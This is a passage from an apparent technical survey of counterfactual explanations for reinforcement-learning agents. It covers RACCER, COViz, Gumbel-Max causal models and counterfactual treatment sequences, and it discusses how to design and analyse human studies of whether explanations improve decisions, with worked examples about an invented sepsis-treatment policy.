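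Any different action counted as a success, so that success rate is less impressive than it looks. The policy chooses a source, a destination and up to ten bikes, so moving six bikes instead of seven would have counted. The counterfactual state also differed from the original in 69% of the features on average, or about 26 of 38, which is far too many for a user to compare. Of the counterfactual states, 18% were impossible, for example because a station held more bikes than it had room for.

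The same paper tested three methods that search through the states an agent can reach by acting in the simulation, and none produced an impossible state. The most thorough method changed 31% of the features but took 191 seconds per explanation. One faster version took 35 seconds and changed 57% of the features, and another took 71 seconds and changed 59%. A hospital might accept a three-minute wait when auditing a policy, but probably not at the bedside. These methods also need a simulator that the builder can reset to any state, and a simulated patient can't be more reliable than the underlying model of the body.

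## Checking whether the altered state is possible, and what the other action would lead to

A counterfactual state can be valid and close to the actual state but still describe a situation that the patient or the game could never reach. In a chess example from Gajcin and Dusparic, a user asks for a position in which the best move would be to move a piece from c4 to c8. FACE, a search method designed for supervised learning, returns a position that looks almost the same as the current one. The user learns something about how the program judges positions, but no series of legal moves leads to the one FACE returned.

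### Distance in features and distance in actions

For a loan applicant, the size of a change is a fair guide to the effort it takes. But in a sequential task, the rules of the environment determine which states lead to which, so how different two states look can be a poor guide to how many actions separate them.

Suppose each dose of the drug raises the first invented patient's pressure by 5 and lowers lactate by 0.5. Two doses bring the pressure to 70 and the lactate to 2. With 2.5 litres of fluid given, D is then −0.5 + 0 + 0.5 = 0, so the policy recommends fluid. The scaled changes add up to 2. They would add up to 1.5 if the pressure rose to 75 and nothing else changed, but no number of doses can produce that closer state, because the drug also lowers lactate.

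Gajcin and Dusparic took seven criteria for counterfactuals from supervised learning and adapted them to sequential decisions.

| Criterion | For a single prediction | For a sequence of decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | The model gives the desired output | The agent takes the desired action, or follows the desired plan |
| Proximity | The features are similar | The state is also only a few actions away |
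| Actionability | Fixed features, such as a person's age, stay the same | So does anything the environment's rules fix, such as the position of a goal |
| Sparsity | Few features change | Some changes cost more than others |
| Realism | The case resembles the training examples | There is no training set, so the builder needs another standard, such as the states the agent visits |
| Causality | Features change together as they would in reality | The environment's own actions can ensure this |
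| Recourse | The user gets a list of steps to take | The environment must allow those steps |

They add that chance also affects the outcome. An applicant may follow a bank's year-old advice and still be rejected because the bank has since raised its threshold.

### Judging the three altered patients

The search in the previous section found three ways to switch the first patient's recommendation to fluid by changing one feature.

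| Altered state | Could any patient be in it? | Could this patient get there? |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure of 75 | Yes | Pressure can rise that far, but other values may change on the way |
| Lactate of 0 | No | No |
| 1 litre of fluid given | Yes | No, because the patient has already had 2.5 litres |

For a patient who had been given 3 litres, lactate would have to fall to −1, which is impossible. The formula has no limits on its inputs, so the builder has to set them.

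The state with 1 litre is no use as advice. It may also mislead readers about the past, because the policy might not recommend fluid now even if the doctor had given only 1 litre. Suppose the other 1.5 litres raised the patient's pressure by 5. Without them, the pressure would be 55, D would be 1 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.5, and the policy would still recommend the drug. The altered state fails the causality criterion because it removes the fluid but keeps its effect on pressure.

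An unreachable state can still be useful to a tester. Elashkin and Grumberg deliberately include states the agent might never reach, to examine the policy's logic. An acceptance tester has good reason to test the policy on a patient who has had 1 litre, since such patients will come to the ward. Testing a lactate of 0 only shows how the formula behaves outside the range of real patients.

### How RACCER searches for reachable states

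Gajcin and Dusparic (2023), in *RACCER*, turned these ideas into a search method. It looks for a series of actions that leads from the actual state to one in which the policy takes the desired action. It scores each series on three measures, and lower is better for all of them:

- **Reachability, R,** is the number of actions in the series, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.
- **Fidelity, F,** is 1 minus the probability that the agent itself would take all those actions.
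- **Uncertainty, U,** is 1 minus the probability that the policy takes the desired action at the end of the series.

The total to minimise is

L = αR + βF + γU

where α, β and γ are weights. Fidelity here concerns the path to the counterfactual state, not the faithfulness of the explanation. Suppose an agent needs either a red or a blue key to open a door, and it prefers the blue one. An explanation that it would have gone to the door if it had first collected the red key would give a misleading picture of how it behaves.

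The program builds a tree of possible futures in a simulator. In each round, it picks a promising state, or one it has rarely explored, tries every available action there and scores the results. After 300 rounds, it discards states in which the policy doesn't take the desired action and returns the remaining state with the lowest total score.

For the first patient, suppose each dose works with probability 0.8 and otherwise changes nothing. Two doses then lead to a fluid recommendation with probability 0.64, so U is 0.36. Always giving a third dose raises the probability to 0.90 but makes the path longer.

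The fidelity measure is less convincing. RACCER converts Q-values into probabilities with the same exponential formula as SARFA. D is 1.5 before the first dose and 0.75 before the second, if the first one works. The formula gives probabilities of 0.82 and 0.68 for the drug, so F is 1 − 0.82 × 0.68 = 0.44, even though the policy recommends the drug both times. As with SARFA, the result depends on the scale of the rewards.

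The program estimates U from only ten simulated runs, so a true probability of 80% could easily come out as 70% or 90%. The paper's formula for this estimate also leaves out the "1 −", so anyone rebuilding the method should check the signs.

### What the tests of RACCER found

Gajcin and Dusparic compared RACCER with GANterfactual-RL, the image-translation method, on two small grid games. In one, the agent has to shoot a dragon while trees and walls may grow back in its way. In the other, it crosses a frozen lake where a move on ice sometimes fails.

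| Measure | Dragon: GANterfactual-RL | Dragon: RACCER | Lake: GANterfactual-RL | Lake: RACCER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that produced a state | 100% | 75% | 100% | 81% |
| Realistic states | 76% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Valid states | 58% | 100% | 46% | 100% |
| Reachability (lower is better) | 0.98 | 0.13 | 1.0 | 0.15 |
| Uncertainty (lower is better) | 0.99 | 0.18 | 1.0 | 0.08 |

The last two rows exaggerate the difference. The researchers searched for each GANterfactual-RL state in a tree of limited depth and gave it the worst score, 1, if they didn't find it. Some of the states they didn't find may have been reachable by a longer route. GANterfactual-RL was also designed for images, not small grids.

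RACCER achieves perfect validity because it discards every invalid state, but this leaves some requests unanswered. In the dragon game, 123 of 500 requests went unanswered. In 80 of them, the user had asked for an action that a well-trained agent would never take in that situation, so "no reachable state" was arguably the right answer. In the other 43, the search failed.

In a study with 121 people, those who saw RACCER's states predicted the agents' actions correctly 76% of the time, compared with 71% for GANterfactual-RL. They were no better at judging which of two agents was cheaper or faster (53% versus 59%, a difference that could be due to chance). RACCER's states were also valid more often, so the study doesn't show that reachability caused the better predictions.

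### Looking ahead and looking back

Psychologists distinguish a counterfactual statement, such as "had your income been higher, you would have got the loan," from a prefactual one, such as "if your income rises, you will get it next time." The original RACCER gives only the prefactual kind, but newer software by Gajcin and colleagues includes a version for each. RACCER-Advance searches forward from the current state. RACCER-Rewind goes back several steps, replaces some of the past actions and simulates what would have followed. For the patient who has had 2.5 litres, only Rewind could produce a state with 1 litre given, and it would adjust the pressure to match.

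Both versions replace the tree with an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best series of actions found so far. They are the two faster search methods from the bicycle-hire test.

### Two questions that are easy to confuse

A counterfactual state shows when the policy would choose a different action, but not what would happen if the doctor took that action now. Predicting that outcome requires a model of how patients respond to treatment, applied to the patient's actual state.

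The policy's threshold for recommending fluid may be wrong, so a doctor who reads that the policy would recommend fluid at a pressure of 75 can't conclude from this that fluid is dangerous at 60.

The drug's Q-value is 1.5 higher than the fluid's, but that gap may not be a reliable estimate of how the outcomes would differ. A policy for hospital patients usually learns from past records, and each record shows only the treatment the patient received. If doctors rarely gave fluid to patients like this one, the Q-value for fluid is largely guesswork. An agent that picks the action with the highest estimate will also tend to pick actions whose value it has overestimated.

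Records can mislead even when they contain plenty of examples of both treatments. Suppose 100 patients look identical in the records, but doctors could see that half of them were sicker and didn't write it down. With either treatment, 40% of the sicker patients and 80% of the others survive. Doctors gave the drug to 40 of the 50 sicker patients and to 10 of the others, and gave fluid to the rest. Of those who got the drug, 48% survived, compared with 72% of those who got fluid. A policy trained on these records would strongly favor fluid, although the treatments are equally good. Statisticians call the unrecorded severity a hidden confounder.

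### COViz: showing both futures

If a good simulator exists, one can try the other action in it. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) does this for an agent driving on a simulated motorway. Its method, COViz, makes the agent take its second-best action and then follow its own policy for seven steps. COViz then resets the simulator and lets the agent continue with the action it preferred. A video shows the agent's car in green and the alternative as a red rectangle that moves away from it.

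To choose which moments to show, the program compares the two futures where they end:

I(s) = |V(end of the actual future) − V(end of the alternative future)|

V is the agent's estimate of the return from a state, so a high score means that the choice mattered according to that estimate.

The researchers trained three agents with different rewards for changing lanes, driving fast and keeping to the right-hand lane. After watching four scenes of an agent, participants judged which of two rewards the agent prioritized. Some also saw bars showing the reward decomposition of the agent's Q-values. Each person saw one type of explanation in the first study and three in the second.

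| Explanation | Share correct, first study (115 people) | Share correct, second study (49 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Selected scenes only | 0.31 | not tested |
| COViz | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Reward decomposition | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| COViz with reward decomposition | 0.64 | 0.63 |

The combination did significantly better than either explanation alone in both studies. This makes sense because the bars show which reward the agent expects and the video shows how the agent acts to earn it. Participants in the second study always saw the combination last, so practice may have helped, but the same pattern appeared in the first study, which didn't have that problem.

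The evidence for COViz on its own is weak. Amitai and colleagues report no significance test comparing it with showing only the selected scenes. They describe both single explanations as better than guessing, but someone guessing between two rewards would be right half the time. Unless the scoring was stricter than a choice between two rewards, neither explanation did as well as guessing.

Participants' preferences didn't match their performance. In the second study, 28 of the 49 participants ranked COViz first and 26 ranked the combination last. One called it too confusing.

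COViz changes only one action, and the agent may quickly undo the difference. When the researchers chose moments by the gap between Q-values instead, the agents returned to their original path so fast that the two futures looked almost the same. The same would happen with the invented policy. If the doctor gives the first patient half a litre of fluid and nothing else changes, D rises to 2 and the policy recommends the drug straight away. COViz would then compare giving the drug now with giving it slightly later, but a doctor who prefers fluids first wants to see several hours of fluid. Amitai and colleagues suggest forcing a whole sequence of actions. An earlier method by van der Waa and colleagues, which Gajcin and Dusparic describe, similarly follows an alternative policy for a set number of steps and lists the results that only one of the two policies leads to.

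### Separating the effect of treatment from luck

When chance plays a part, two simulated futures can differ even if the actions make no difference. The researchers behind *Look Back* distinguish an ordinary world model, which imagines the alternative future from scratch, from a counterfactual one, which keeps the luck of what actually happened. A structural causal model makes this precise by writing the next state as

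next state = f(state, action, u)

where u stands for everything else that affects the result. To find out what another action would have led to, one works out u from what happened, changes the action, and computes the result with the same u.

Suppose the drug raises pressure by 5 on average and fluid raises it by 2. A patient at 60 gets the drug and reaches 62 instead of the expected 65, so u is −3. An ordinary model predicts that fluid would have brought the pressure to 62. The counterfactual model predicts 60 + 2 − 3 = 59. The counterfactual prediction is better if the −3 came from something like blood loss, which would have lowered the pressure under either treatment. If this patient just responds poorly to the drug, the −3 shouldn't carry over to fluid.

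Data on how patients usually respond can't show whether a particular patient would have recovered with a different treatment. Suppose half of all patients would recover if given the drug and half would recover if given fluid, and one patient gets the drug and doesn't recover. Fluid would not have helped if the same patients recover under either treatment, but it would have helped if the patients who don't recover with the drug are exactly those who recover with fluid. The recovery rates are the same in both cases.

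Most researchers get round this by assuming a particular causal model. A common choice comes from *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (2019). It gives each possible next state a score,

score = log(probability of that state) + random number

and the state with the highest score occurs. The random numbers come from a fixed distribution, called the Gumbel distribution, and stay the same when the action changes. The result therefore changes only if the new action makes the outcome that occurred less likely relative to some other outcome. In the example, the probabilities are the same for both treatments, so the model concludes that fluid would not have helped. That conclusion comes from the assumption, not from the data.

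The alternative is to report the range of answers across all compatible models. If both treatments have a 50% recovery rate, the probability that fluid would have helped this patient lies anywhere between 0 and 1. If the rate for fluid is 80%, the range narrows to between 0.6 and 1, and the Gumbel-Max model gives 0.6. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) warns that such ranges are often too wide to be useful and get worse over several steps, and adds two assumptions to narrow them. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) also allows for uncertainty about the probabilities themselves.

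The choice of causal model matters less for training an agent. *Look Back* uses counterfactual futures only as a baseline for judging how good an action was, and any causal model consistent with the probabilities keeps the training signal correct on average. But a doctor asking about one patient gets a different answer from each model.

### Finding a better sequence of treatments

Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, used the Gumbel-Max model to look back over a whole course of treatment. Their method finds the sequence of actions that would have led to the best expected outcome while differing from the actual sequence in at most k actions. It works backwards from the last step and, for each state and number of changes left, compares keeping the actual action with replacing it.

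They applied it to records of 73 people who had each received 10 to 20 weekly sessions of therapy for depression. The state was one of five levels of severity, and the action was the theme of the session, chosen from 11. For most patients, changing up to three themes would have improved the outcome only modestly. The expected improvement was above 3% for 20% of them and 9.5% for one patient. The method suggested replacing some sessions on changing thought patterns with sessions on becoming more active, especially when the patient had begun to get worse. A clinical psychologist who had worked on the original trial found this sensible, because changing thought patterns is hard to work on with severely depressed patients.

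To guard against gaps in the records, the method never recommends a theme for a level of severity at which no therapist in the data used it. But the model assumes that no unrecorded factor affected both the choice of theme and the patient's progress, and a therapist may well choose a theme because of something that a five-point scale misses. Tsirtsis and colleagues state that the usefulness of their explanations depends crucially on the causal model, and they did not test the explanations on therapists. Their method explains how human decisions might have turned out better, not why a trained policy made a recommendation.

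Five levels of severity are too coarse for intensive care, where measurements vary continuously. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2023), in *Finding Counterfactually Optimal Action Sequences in Continuous State Spaces*, extended the approach to such data by assuming that u can be worked out exactly from what happened, as in the blood-pressure example. Even unlimited data may not identify the right model among those that satisfy this assumption, so their experiments used a narrower class, in which each measurement has its own source of luck and models that fit the data equally well give the same counterfactual answers. Finding the best action sequence is also much harder with continuous states. They proved that no efficient method can be expected to solve every case, but their search was fast on real patient data.

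### Explanations from learned world models

An agent that has learned a world model can predict the result of another action without a separate simulator. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (Yu, Ruan and Xing, 2023) trains a model that traces an action's effects from one variable to the next until they reach the reward. For the invented patient, the chain might run from fluid to higher pressure to reward. The model learns its causal diagram from experience, whereas earlier methods of this kind needed an expert to draw one by hand.

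The forward and reverse models of Singh and colleagues can address both questions, but their study tested only the reverse model's images. Seventy people watched agents fail to make coffee in a simulated world and tried to identify what had changed in it. The researchers had trained the agents in worlds that never changed so that any change would make them fail. People who saw the images were right 65% of the time, compared with 27% for those who didn't. This result supports showing people what the agent expected to see, but it doesn't show that the forward model's predictions are accurate or helpful to people.

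A learned model is also least reliable in unfamiliar situations. Singh and colleagues note that world models tend to forget environment behavior that has little bearing on the agent's policy, and *Look Back* warns that errors can build up over a series of imagined steps. A user who asks about an action the agent avoids is therefore often asking about situations that its model predicts least accurately.

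## Setting up a test of whether an explanation helps

Finding out whether an explanation helps takes an experiment with people. For the invented policy, it would go like this:

1. Decide what participants should do better because of the explanation, such as predicting the policy's recommendations or choosing the better treatment.
2. Settle the right answer for each case without using the policy.
3. Choose a set of cases that includes plenty in which the policy's advice is wrong.
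4. Assign participants at random to get no advice, advice alone, or advice with the explanation.
5. Compare how often each group accepts right advice, accepts wrong advice, and decides correctly.

### Choosing what to measure

Gyevnar and Towers compare several tasks that show what people can do with an explanation. The first four rows of the table come from their list, and the remaining rows are other tasks researchers have used.

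| Task for participants | What success shows | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the agent's next action | They can follow how the policy responds to a state | Some actions are easy to guess, and one action means little in an episode of hundreds |
| Identify the agent's goal | They know what the agent is working towards | Researchers must train a separate agent for each goal |
| Identify its next sub-goal | They can follow its plan over the next few steps | There is no agreed way to establish the true sub-goal |
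| Find a change to the state that would alter the action | They know what the decision depends on | Checking that a change is the smallest takes a lot of computing |
| Find a fault | They can tell what is going wrong | A planted fault may be easier to spot than a real one |
| Choose between two agents | They can tell which agent suits a purpose | They may still be unable to judge a single recommendation |
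| Make the decision themselves | Their decisions improve | Someone must know the right decision |

The explanation must not reveal the answer to the test question. Someone who has just seen a counterfactual state already knows one change that would alter the action, so the fourth task has to use a different state. A doctor always sees the policy's recommendation for the current patient, so a test of whether the doctor can predict recommendations has to use another patient.

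An explanation that helps people with one task may not help them with another. One explanation that Towers and colleagues tested was a sentence stating the agent's next action. Anyone who read it could have named that action, but participants picked the right goal from four options only 28.7% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Similarly, RACCER's reachable states helped people predict actions but did not help them compare agents. A doctor who can predict a recommendation may also still not know whether to follow it.

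Gyevnar and Towers use "objective" for observed human behaviour, whereas *XRL-Bench* (2024), a benchmark for explanation methods, uses it for properties that a program can compute without participants, such as fidelity. *XRL-Bench* argues for leaving people out because they tend to favour simple explanations, so a study may measure persuasiveness instead. But a study of people's decisions can detect persuasion if some of the advice is wrong.

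### Which groups to compare

The group without advice shows how well people decide on their own, and comparing it with the advice-alone group shows the effect of the advice. Only comparing advice alone with advice plus the explanation isolates the explanation's effect. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants saw an AI's answer first and its explanation afterwards. Their accuracy rose substantially, to 49.8%, when they saw the answer, and was 48.8% after the explanation. If the experiment had measured accuracy only before the answer and after the explanation, the gain from the answer would have looked like an effect of the explanation.

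A fourth group that sees a meaningless explanation is also worth adding. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) reanalysed an experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Highlighting the words that mattered to the AI raised accuracy by 10 percentage points over showing the AI's answer alone, while highlighting random words raised it by 7. An earlier analysis of the same experiment, *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024), suggests why. The AI was consistently better than the participants, so anything that made them agree with it more often would have improved their results.

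Researchers must also choose whether participants decide once, with the advice in front of them, or make an initial decision first and then revise it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of appropriate reliance, and 20 of them used the two-step version. Its advantage is that it shows who changed their mind. If a doctor had already chosen the drug and the policy recommends it too, the doctor's final choice reveals nothing about reliance, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out. Two measures therefore use only cases of disagreement:

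- **Relative AI reliance** is how often people who start out wrong switch to right advice.
- **Relative self-reliance** is how often people who start out right keep their decision against wrong advice.

People who answer before seeing the advice may cling to their first answer. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) adds that in many workplaces nobody makes an independent decision before seeing the advice. The test should present the case and the advice in whichever order the hospital will use, even if that means learning less about who changed their mind.

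### Deciding what counts as a right answer

The standard for judging the policy's advice has to come from simulated patients, for whom researchers can compute the result of each treatment, or from a panel of experts who haven't seen the advice. The policy's own Q-values can't serve as the standard, because the policy always recommends the action with the highest one and would never be wrong. Patients' records can't either, because they show the result of only the treatment each patient received.

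In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 participants judged whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from a language model. A panel of three car experts had settled the right answers without seeing that advice or the sales website's own price rating. The researchers then chose the listings so that the advice was right in exactly 75% of them. Doctors probably disagree more about treating sepsis than car experts do about prices, so a medical panel may have to leave out cases it can't agree on, and the results would then cover only the clearer cases.

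### When more correct decisions mislead

Suppose people judge 100 cases in which there are two possible treatments and one is better. Rejecting wrong advice then always means choosing correctly, so

correct decisions = right advice accepted + wrong advice rejected

With advice alone, people accept 80% of right advice and 60% of wrong advice. An explanation raises these figures to 90% and 70%.

| | Agent right in 70 cases | Agent right in 30 cases |
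|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 56 + 12 = 68 | 24 + 28 = 52 |
| Advice with explanation | 63 + 9 = 72 | 27 + 21 = 48 |

With the better agent, the explanation appears to help, and people even beat the 70 correct decisions they would get by always following the advice. With the worse agent, the same explanation does harm. In both columns, acceptance rose by 10 percentage points whether the advice was right or wrong. The explanation persuaded people to agree with the agent without helping them tell right advice from wrong. (Some analyses compare odds instead of percentage points. On that scale, the gap between right and wrong advice would have widened, so researchers should choose the scale before they collect data.)

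Suppose another explanation leaves acceptance of right advice at 80% but lowers acceptance of wrong advice to 50%. It gives 71 correct decisions with the better agent and 59 with the worse one. A team that tested only the better agent and counted correct decisions would pick the persuasive explanation, because it gives 72 correct decisions with that agent.

The example assumes that people treat both agents alike, but they might notice that the worse one is often wrong and stop following its advice. They would need feedback to notice this, though, and doctors may not get it for days, if at all.

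The used-car experiment produced a similar pattern. Explanations raised the share of correct decisions by about 3 percentage points, which was only just statistically significant. Participants accepted right advice more often (74.6% instead of 69.9%) and wrong advice slightly more often (62.3% instead of 60.0%). Mishra and colleagues could not detect a difference between the two increases, so they had no evidence that explanations helped people spot errors. All four groups, with or without explanations, scored between 62% and 67%, below the 75% they would have reached by accepting all the advice.

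Accuracy can also stay about the same while reliance changes. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), preliminary results suggested that people who saw predicted outcomes rejected fewer wrong recommendations, but accuracy was between 65.5% and 66.9% in every group.

The overall acceptance rate is no better a guide. In the invented example, people with advice alone and the better agent accept 74 recommendations, close to the 70 that are right, but they still make 32 mistakes by rejecting 14 right recommendations and accepting 18 wrong ones. The 2024 reanalysis by Guo and colleagues found the same problem in an experiment with questions from a law-school admission test. Participants accepted the AI's answers somewhat too often, but this caused little of their loss, most of which came from misjudging which answers to accept.

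### How many people and cases

Mishra and colleagues had 60 people in each of four groups, and each person judged 16 cars. They calculate that the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 5.9 percentage points between two groups. If scores varied as much in the invented example, detecting the rise from 68 to 72 would take about 130 people per group. The studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed had 309 participants on average, or about 100 per group if split three ways. Most participants were lay people, who are much easier to recruit than intensive-care doctors.

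A study with few cases of wrong advice can also easily miss the harm an explanation does. In the used-car experiment, one group saw only the overall advice, while another also saw explanations and separate assessments of the photos and the specifications. The second group accepted right advice more often, by 9.6 percentage points, but rejected wrong advice less often, by 8.4 points. Across all four groups in the experiment, the differences were statistically significant for right advice but not for wrong advice, on which the researchers had only a third as much data.

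### Measuring the influence of advice

For a dose or another number, researchers can measure how far the advice moved someone's decision:

influence = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose a doctor plans to give 0.1 units of the drug, the policy recommends 0.3, and the doctor settles on 0.2. The influence is (0.2 − 0.1) / (0.3 − 0.1) = 0.5, so the doctor moved halfway toward the recommended dose. A value of 0 means the doctor ignored the advice, and 1 means the doctor adopted it in full. If the initial dose equals the recommended dose, the influence is undefined because the formula divides by zero.

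The formula doesn't include the best dose, so it can't measure the quality of the decision. The influence is 0.5 in this example, but the advice improved the doctor's decision if the best dose is 0.3 and made it worse if the best dose is 0.1. Raees and Papangelis make the same objection to counting how often people agree with advice or switch to it. An explanation that raises influence helps only if it does so mainly when the advice is better than the person's first choice.

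### Comparing the gain with what was possible

An explanation may also fail because there was little to gain. *Explanations are a Means to an End* proposes a calculation based on decision theory to make before the study. Researchers list the possible actions and the possible conditions of the patient, estimate how likely each condition is, and assign a value to each combination of action and condition.

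In the paper's example, a doctor decides whether to take a biopsy. A biopsy is worth 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, and waiting is worth 0.5 either way. If the chance of disease is 30%, a biopsy has an expected value of 0.3, so waiting is better. Evidence that raises the chance to 70% has value here because it changes the decision, but evidence that raises it to only 40% has none because waiting is still better.

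The potential gain is the best score anyone could get by making full use of the information about each patient, minus the best score they could get by treating every patient alike. Suppose the drug is the better treatment in 60 of the 100 invented cases, and a perfect reader of the records would choose correctly in 90. Always giving the drug scores 60, so the potential gain is 30 points. Suppose also that people given advice without an explanation score 68. If adding an explanation raises their score to 72, it achieves 4 of the remaining 22 points.

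The paper also proves that the perfect reader gains nothing from an explanation, because a program computes the explanation from the patient's data and the recommendation, which the reader already has. An explanation can therefore help only by getting people to use that information better. In one set of experiments, people judged whether product reviews were positive. Most of the explanations contained almost no information that participants' judgements didn't already reflect, and their measured effect on accuracy ranged from −2 to +1 percentage points. Researchers could have predicted this from a small pilot without explanations.

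### Training explanations on people's decisions

One can train a system to produce explanations that lead to better decisions. Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, for a task in which people judge whether a person or an AI wrote a short text. The explanations list features to look for without saying which of the two wrote it.

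The researchers first collected 21,263 judgements from 2,452 volunteers, who were right only 51.3% of the time with ordinary explanations. They then trained a small network to predict how people would respond to a given text and explanation. They used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write explanations, giving it a higher reward when the network predicted that a correct judgement was more likely. In a new experiment with 693 people, estimated accuracy was 63.7% with these explanations, compared with 55.1% for the best of three alternatives.

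That alternative used the same method but replaced the volunteers' judgements with a language model's. The model was right 76.4% of the time on a task where people did little better than chance, so it is a poor substitute for human participants.

The experiment had no group without explanations, so it doesn't show how much more the trained explanations help than no explanation. Shu and colleagues also acknowledge that the wording of a feature can hint at the answer. Training may have made these hints clearer, so participants could have improved by following them rather than by getting better at weighing the evidence.

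The method's reward also has no term for faithfulness. If the method were applied to a treatment policy, it could produce explanations that improve doctors' decisions but misdescribe why the policy recommended a treatment, so a builder would still have to test the explanations against the policy. Training would require thousands of decisions by doctors on cases with a known right answer.

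## Testing whether people understand the agent better

To test whether counterfactual states help people understand an agent, Olson and colleagues asked 60 people who weren't experts in machine learning to find a fault. Two agents played Space Invaders about equally well, but one couldn't see its own ship. Thirty participants got altered frames from the researchers' generator, and the other thirty got real frames retrieved from recorded play.

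The researchers first had to find a fault that people couldn't spot just by watching. An agent that saw only half the screen stayed in that half, and one that couldn't see bullets spent most of the game hiding under the barriers. Blindness to the ship gave no such clue. The study then went as follows:

1. Participants played the game for five minutes and watched a video of each agent playing a full episode.
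2. They said which agent was malfunctioning, or that they couldn't tell, and which of four kinds of object it couldn't see.
3. They looked at 20 frames, ten for each agent. Beside each frame was its altered or retrieved counterpart, along with highlights marking the differences. For each one, they ticked the objects they thought the agent was paying attention to.
4. They saw a chart that added up their own ticks for each agent, and answered the questions from step 2 again.

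| Answer | Generated frames: before | Generated frames: after | Retrieved frames: before | Retrieved frames: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right agent | 17 (57%) | 27 (90%) | 19 (63%) | 14 (47%) |
| Wrong agent | 10 (33%) | 2 (7%) | 9 (30%) | 9 (30%) |
| Can't tell | 3 (10%) | 1 (3%) | 2 (7%) | 7 (23%) |

Nobody in either group could name the fault after watching the videos. After seeing the frames, 60% of those shown generated frames could, compared with 17% of those shown retrieved frames. Random guessing would identify both the agent and the object 12.5% of the time.

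### What the before-and-after comparison can show

The participants answered the same question about the same agents twice. By the second time, they had thought about it for longer, studied 20 more frames and seen a summary of their own judgements, so some might have improved even without the altered frames. One participant wrote that the chart had influenced their answer the most.

The people with retrieved frames had the same extra steps and got no better, so the gap between 90% and 47% at the end is stronger evidence for the generated frames than the rise from 57%. But the study had no group that saw only the 20 original frames and the chart. The researchers also used a stronger generator setting for the faulty agent to make the changes easier to see, so that agent's frames may have looked different for reasons unrelated to the fault.

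The rise from 57% to 90% is unlikely to be luck. Only three people failed to pick the right agent at the end, so at most three switched away from it. If all three did, 13 must have switched towards it to produce the net gain of ten. If switches in either direction were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 2% of the time. That probability would be even lower if fewer people had switched away.

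Olson and colleagues write in one passage that both kinds of frame made people significantly better at identifying the faulty agent. This can't be right for retrieved frames, because their table shows correct answers falling from 19 to 14. The passage gives a p-value of 0.0009, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if the frames had no effect. A standard test of whether the three counts in the table changed at all gives almost the same figure, and about nine tenths of the result comes from "can't tell" rising from 2 to 7. So the significant change was probably that more people became unsure. Elsewhere the paper reports p = 0.14 for the fall in correct answers, so the retrieved frames may not have done any harm either.

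### How frames with the wrong action exposed the fault

Huber and colleagues later tested Olson's generator on the same two agents, and fewer than a fifth of its frames led to the intended action. Participants in the study still found the fault, but if the frames they saw were similar, most of those frames misinformed them about what the agent would do.

They could do so because they didn't need the action to be right. The generator redraws each frame to fit a new set of action probabilities. With a normal agent, changing the probabilities tends to move the ship, because the agent's choice depends on where the ship is. The blind agent's choice doesn't depend on the ship's position, and Olson and colleagues report that the ship never moved in its altered frames. Participants only had to notice, over ten frames, that the ship stayed still while other things changed.

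Retrieved frames had the opposite problem. Each was a real frame in which the agent had taken the stated action, but the ship was often somewhere else because the frame came from another moment of play. This would happen whether or not the agent could see the ship. Some frames came from a different stage of the game and had far more or far fewer aliens. Although each frame was accurate, these differences hid the pattern that would have revealed the fault.

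Huber and colleagues point out that people can find an object the agent ignores by knowing only what has to change in a frame, but to understand the agent's strategy they also need to know how it has to change. In their example, Ms. Pac-Man doesn't take the shortest route to a pill, and an observer can't tell whether the agent is avoiding a ghost or has failed to recognise the route. In the altered frame, the ghost is gone and the agent takes the short route, which suggests that it was avoiding the ghost. If the agent would not really take that route with the ghost gone, the explanation misleads the observer.

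### Working out an agent's strategy

Huber and colleagues tested this harder kind of understanding with their own method, GANterfactual-RL. They used the three Ms. Pac-Man agents from their validity test. One was rewarded with the normal score, in which blue ghosts are worth the most, one for eating power pills and one for staying alive. For each agent, participants saw five frames with the action it took in each, and chose from a list of six up to two objects that mattered most to its strategy. They scored a point if they picked the right object and no wrong one, and adding Ms. Pac-Man to the answer did not affect the score. Someone picking at random from the 21 possible answers would average 0.29 points out of 3.

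| What participants saw | People analysed | Average score out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Original frames only | 30 | 0.80 |
| Original frames and Olson's altered frames | 28 | 1.18 |
| Original frames and GANterfactual-RL's altered frames | 23 | 1.65 |

GANterfactual-RL has a clear advantage over the original frames alone (p = 0.001), but its advantage over Olson's method is less certain. The reported p-value is 0.038, but the test counted only differences in the predicted direction. Counting both directions would roughly double it to 0.08.

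The paper also concludes that Olson's frames helped, but the evidence for this is even weaker. Huber and colleagues had expected those frames to mislead people, and they tested only whether the group that saw them scored lower than the group that saw no altered frames. It scored higher, and a two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.09.

Each group started with 30 people. The researchers excluded anyone who hadn't looked at any altered frames, wrote nonsense or finished far too quickly. This removed seven people from the GANterfactual-RL group and nobody from the group with only original frames, to which the first criterion couldn't apply. Excluding careless people from one group raises its average even if the explanation does nothing. But if all seven had scored 0, the GANterfactual-RL average would still have been 1.27.

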